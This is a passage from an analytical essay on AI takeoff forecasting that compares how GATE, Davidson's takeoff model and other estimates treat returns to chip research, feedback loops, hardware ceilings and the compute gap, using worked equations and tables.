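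If 27.5% is instead the growth from one year to the next, the continuous rate is 24.3%. The results for the three versions above then fall to 2.6, 5.5 and 95, which are in the same order and still widely spread.

As the fifth column shows, ten times the effort for three years completes thirty years of today's research if λ = 1, but only about four if λ = 0.14. The first result is hard to believe for work that has to wait for trial production. The second seems too pessimistic if AI supplies the extra work, since GATE's low value partly reflects the rising price of human researchers. Neither extreme has much support, and the values in between still give results from about 7-fold to 27-fold, a fourfold difference.

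The estimates differ more for larger increases in research. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI researchers with today's equipment could raise chip research about 100-fold. For that increase, the equation gives a 4.4-fold improvement over three years with GATE's default exponents and about 20,000-fold with Davidson's. In practice, manufacturing delays would keep the improvement far below 20,000-fold.

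The long-run effect does depend on r. If research stays ten times higher indefinitely, chips eventually become 10^r times better than they would have been, but this takes decades when φ is small. Under the two GATE versions with a λ of 0.14, the extra research makes chips 1.34 and 1.36 times better after three years, and 10 and 38 times better after fifty, still ignoring any ceiling. Choosing a return of 5.2 instead of 1.8 would therefore barely change a forecast of a three-year takeoff, but it would make a large difference to a forecast for the rest of the century.

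This makes λ more urgent to settle than the return itself, at least for short forecasts. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists a version of this question among its open problems. Davidson asks how sharply returns would diminish if spending rose within a single year, how many people from neighbouring fields could usefully contribute, and how the answers would change if AI supplied abundant expert labour.

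### When better chips supply more research

The tenfold jump leaves out feedback, because research stays constant afterwards. In the simplest automated loop, research rises in proportion to FLOP per dollar instead. The growth rate is then the initial rate multiplied by h^(λ−φ), where h is the improvement in chips since the loop began. It doubles when h reaches

2^(1/(λ−φ))

With GATE's defaults, λ − φ is 0.0631, so chips must improve by a factor of 2^15.8, or about 59,000, before the growth rate doubles. With a λ of 0.4, λ − φ is 0.323 and chips must improve 8.5-fold. With Davidson's return and no penalty, λ − φ is 0.808 and chips must improve 2.4-fold.

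The equation also implies that this takes 0.5/((λ−φ) × g) years. Each loop in the next table starts with chips improving at 27.5% a year.

| Version | Improvement before growth doubles | Years before growth doubles | Improvement after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE technical paper | 59,000-fold | 29 | 2.3-fold |
| GATE documentation | 460-fold | 16 | 2.4-fold |
| GATE with λ = 0.4 | 8.5-fold | 5.6 | 2.6-fold |
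| Davidson | 3.4-fold | 3.2 | 3.0-fold |
| Davidson without the penalty | 2.4-fold | 2.3 | 3.9-fold |

All five versions are above the acceleration threshold, but in the first, growth takes 29 years to double.

The last column shows that the feedback adds little in three years when it starts from today's pace. Steady growth at 27.5% would make chips 2.3 times better, while the most responsive loop makes them 3.9 times better. The additional factor of 1.7 is small compared with a compute gap of 10,000.

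Feedback has a much larger effect if AI begins with a large jump in research. Suppose AI starts by doing ten times as much research as is done today, and the amount then rises with FLOP per dollar. Under GATE's default exponents, chips improve 3.3-fold in three years, slightly more than the 3-fold improvement from the jump alone. With a λ of 0.4, they improve 31-fold, compared with 6.8-fold from the jump alone. With Davidson's exponents, the equation gives infinite improvement after about 15 months, or after five months without the penalty. Physical limits and the time needed to make chips would stop this long before then. Realistic ceilings and delays therefore matter more in a model with a high λ than in one with a low λ.

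These calculations isolate one feedback loop and are not runs of GATE or the Full Takeoff Model, which also include software, changing budgets, the wider economy and limits on production. The calculations also assume that AI does all of the research. If laboratories and test equipment supply a fixed share of the research input, feedback is weaker in every version of the calculation.

### What a ceiling does to acceleration

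With GATE's taper, which slows progress as chips approach their ceiling, the growth rate in the automated loop becomes

g · h^(λ−φ) · (1 − ln h / ln M)

Here M is the ceiling as a multiple of the starting level, which is 100,000 by default.

At the start, each 1% improvement in chips raises the middle factor by (λ−φ)% and lowers the last factor by (1/ln M)%. The loop therefore speeds up at first only if

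λ − φ > 1/ln M

The natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5, so the difference between λ and φ has to exceed 0.087 for progress not to slow from the start. GATE's default difference is only 0.063, so progress slows from the first improvement, even though the return of 1.8 is above the simple threshold of 1. The growth rate falls from 27.5% to 25% after a tenfold improvement, 22% after a 100-fold improvement and 17% after a 1,000-fold improvement.

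The version in GATE's documentation just passes the test, with a difference of 0.113. Its growth rate peaks only 4% above the starting rate, when chips are about 14 times better, and then declines. With a λ of 0.4, growth peaks at four times the starting rate, and the rate doubles after a 23-fold improvement instead of an 8.5-fold one. With Davidson's exponents but GATE's taper, growth peaks at 38 times the starting rate.

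The distance to the ceiling can therefore determine whether growth accelerates. GATE's default exponents would produce some initial acceleration if the ceiling were more than about 7.6 million times the starting level. The top of Epoch AI's range is only slightly above that threshold, at 10 million times the default starting level. Forethought estimates that the ceiling for the current way of making chips is 100 times today's level. With that ceiling, neither version with a λ of 0.14 accelerates. Even with Davidson's return and no penalty, the growth rate peaks at about four times its starting value instead of more than 400 times.

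The same issue arises in software models. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses separate parameters for the initial speed-up from automation, whether progress then accelerates, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. A single r for chips leaves out the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits, which both strongly affect the results of the calculations above.

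GATE gives software the same kind of taper as hardware. Greenblatt, in *GATE review*, found it unclear how the model handles falling returns to software research near software's limits, and counted this among the most important questions about takeoff. The calculation above suggests that the same question matters for hardware. A linear taper on a logarithmic scale is convenient, but progress might instead continue almost unhindered for several more factors of ten and then stop abruptly. GATE's defaults would then produce a slight acceleration until chips came close to the ceiling.

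### When the return matters little

The hardware return has little effect on takeoff speed if takeoff is short. The simplified calculation with human investment shows this most directly when the compute gap and software return vary together with the hardware return.

| Conditions | Takeoff with a hardware return of 3 | Takeoff with a hardware return of 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute gap of 100 | 3.2 years | 2.4 years |
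| Central values | 9.0 years | 6.6 years |
| Compute gap of 100 million | 18.8 years | 13.4 years |
| Software return of 5 | 4.2 years | 3.6 years |
| Software return of 0.8 | 10.2 years | 7.3 years |

Changing the hardware return makes less than a year's difference when the compute gap is 100, but more than five years' difference when the gap is 100 million. A test of the return that held the gap at its default would show neither result, which supports the reviewer's objection.

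Slow replacement of old chips also weakens the effect. Suppose research rises tenfold and, with Davidson's return and no penalty, the best chip design becomes 140 times better in three years. If spending on chips stays constant and 30% of existing computing capacity wears out each year, as in GATE, the world's total capacity rises only about 53-fold. If each design also takes a year to reach the market, as Davidson assumes on average, the total rises 18-fold. With GATE's default exponents and the same delays, it rises about 2.5-fold.

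The delays reduce the difference between the two versions from a factor of 47 to a factor of seven. That is still large, but it follows a tenfold jump in research that lasts three years. In a one-year takeoff with a one-year delay, there would be no difference. Growing budgets would increase the difference, because new chips would then make up more of the world's computation.

Fast software progress makes the hardware return less important too. With a software return of 5, Davidson's optimistic value, software progress covers most of the compute gap by itself, and raising the hardware return from 3 to 7.1 shortens takeoff by only about half a year.

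Progress after full automation may depend even less on chips, because software could improve rapidly before many new chips arrived. In 2023, Davidson's best guess was that AI would go from matching professionals at all cognitive tasks to greatly surpassing people in less than a year, mainly because AI could increase software research more than tenfold when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. In his longer report that year, he put the chance that software research could sustain acceleration by itself at about 65%, and expected such an acceleration to make software 100 to 1,000 times more efficient.

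### When the return matters a lot

The return matters most when takeoff is slow enough for chip research to produce several generations of hardware. The reviewer of Davidson's report thinks the compute gap may be larger than 10,000, which would make such a slow takeoff more likely. Davidson in effect averages several estimates of the gap, but the reviewer argues that some of them are only lower bounds. For example, language models seem likely to solve some test tasks with about 10,000 times less computation than others, and economic tasks are more varied than those tests. Tasks that AI must learn by trial and error could widen the gap by another factor of 10,000.

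If both factors apply and such tasks matter economically, the gap could exceed 100 million. On the simplified calculation, takeoff would last 13 to 19 years, depending on the hardware return. The reviewer isn't confident in this outcome and also sees a good chance of a much faster takeoff through new techniques that the model can't represent. More recent evidence favours the faster case. *Takeoff speeds update* lowered the training requirement, which leaves less room for a large gap, and the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are even shorter.

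The hardware return would also matter more if software returns were weak. With a software return of 0.8, raising the hardware return from 3 to 7.1 shortens takeoff by about three years, roughly five times the effect when the software return is 5. The difference could be greater once AI does the research, because a weak software feedback loop may need better chips to keep accelerating.

Software progress may depend on hardware progress. Davidson considers the possibility that many new algorithms help only because computers have become powerful enough to use them. If so, software research would slow down with a fixed stock of chips, and past data would overstate the return to software research.

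A test of chess programs gives mixed evidence on whether newer algorithms benefit more from better hardware. It compared Fritz from 1998 with Stockfish from 2021 at two levels of computation about 100 times apart. Stockfish matched Fritz's strength with one-hundredth of the computation at the lower level and about one five-hundredth at the higher one, so by this measure its advantage grew with better hardware. But its lead in playing strength fell from 1,000 rating points at the lower level to about 800 at the higher one. Davidson took the result as a small reason to doubt that software could accelerate alone, and lowered the probability that it could from about 70% to 65%.

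If the efficiency measure is the relevant one, a low hardware return would slow takeoff in two ways, by making chips worse and by leaving algorithms less computation to exploit. Models that simply multiply hardware by software leave out the second effect, so they would underestimate how much the hardware return matters, especially over a long takeoff.

Finally, a high return can't produce much acceleration unless chips still have a lot of room to improve. If chips could improve only 100-fold, they could cover at most half of a 10,000-fold compute gap on a logarithmic scale, whatever the return. If they could improve a million-fold, they could cover the whole gap, and the exponents would determine whether that took years or decades.
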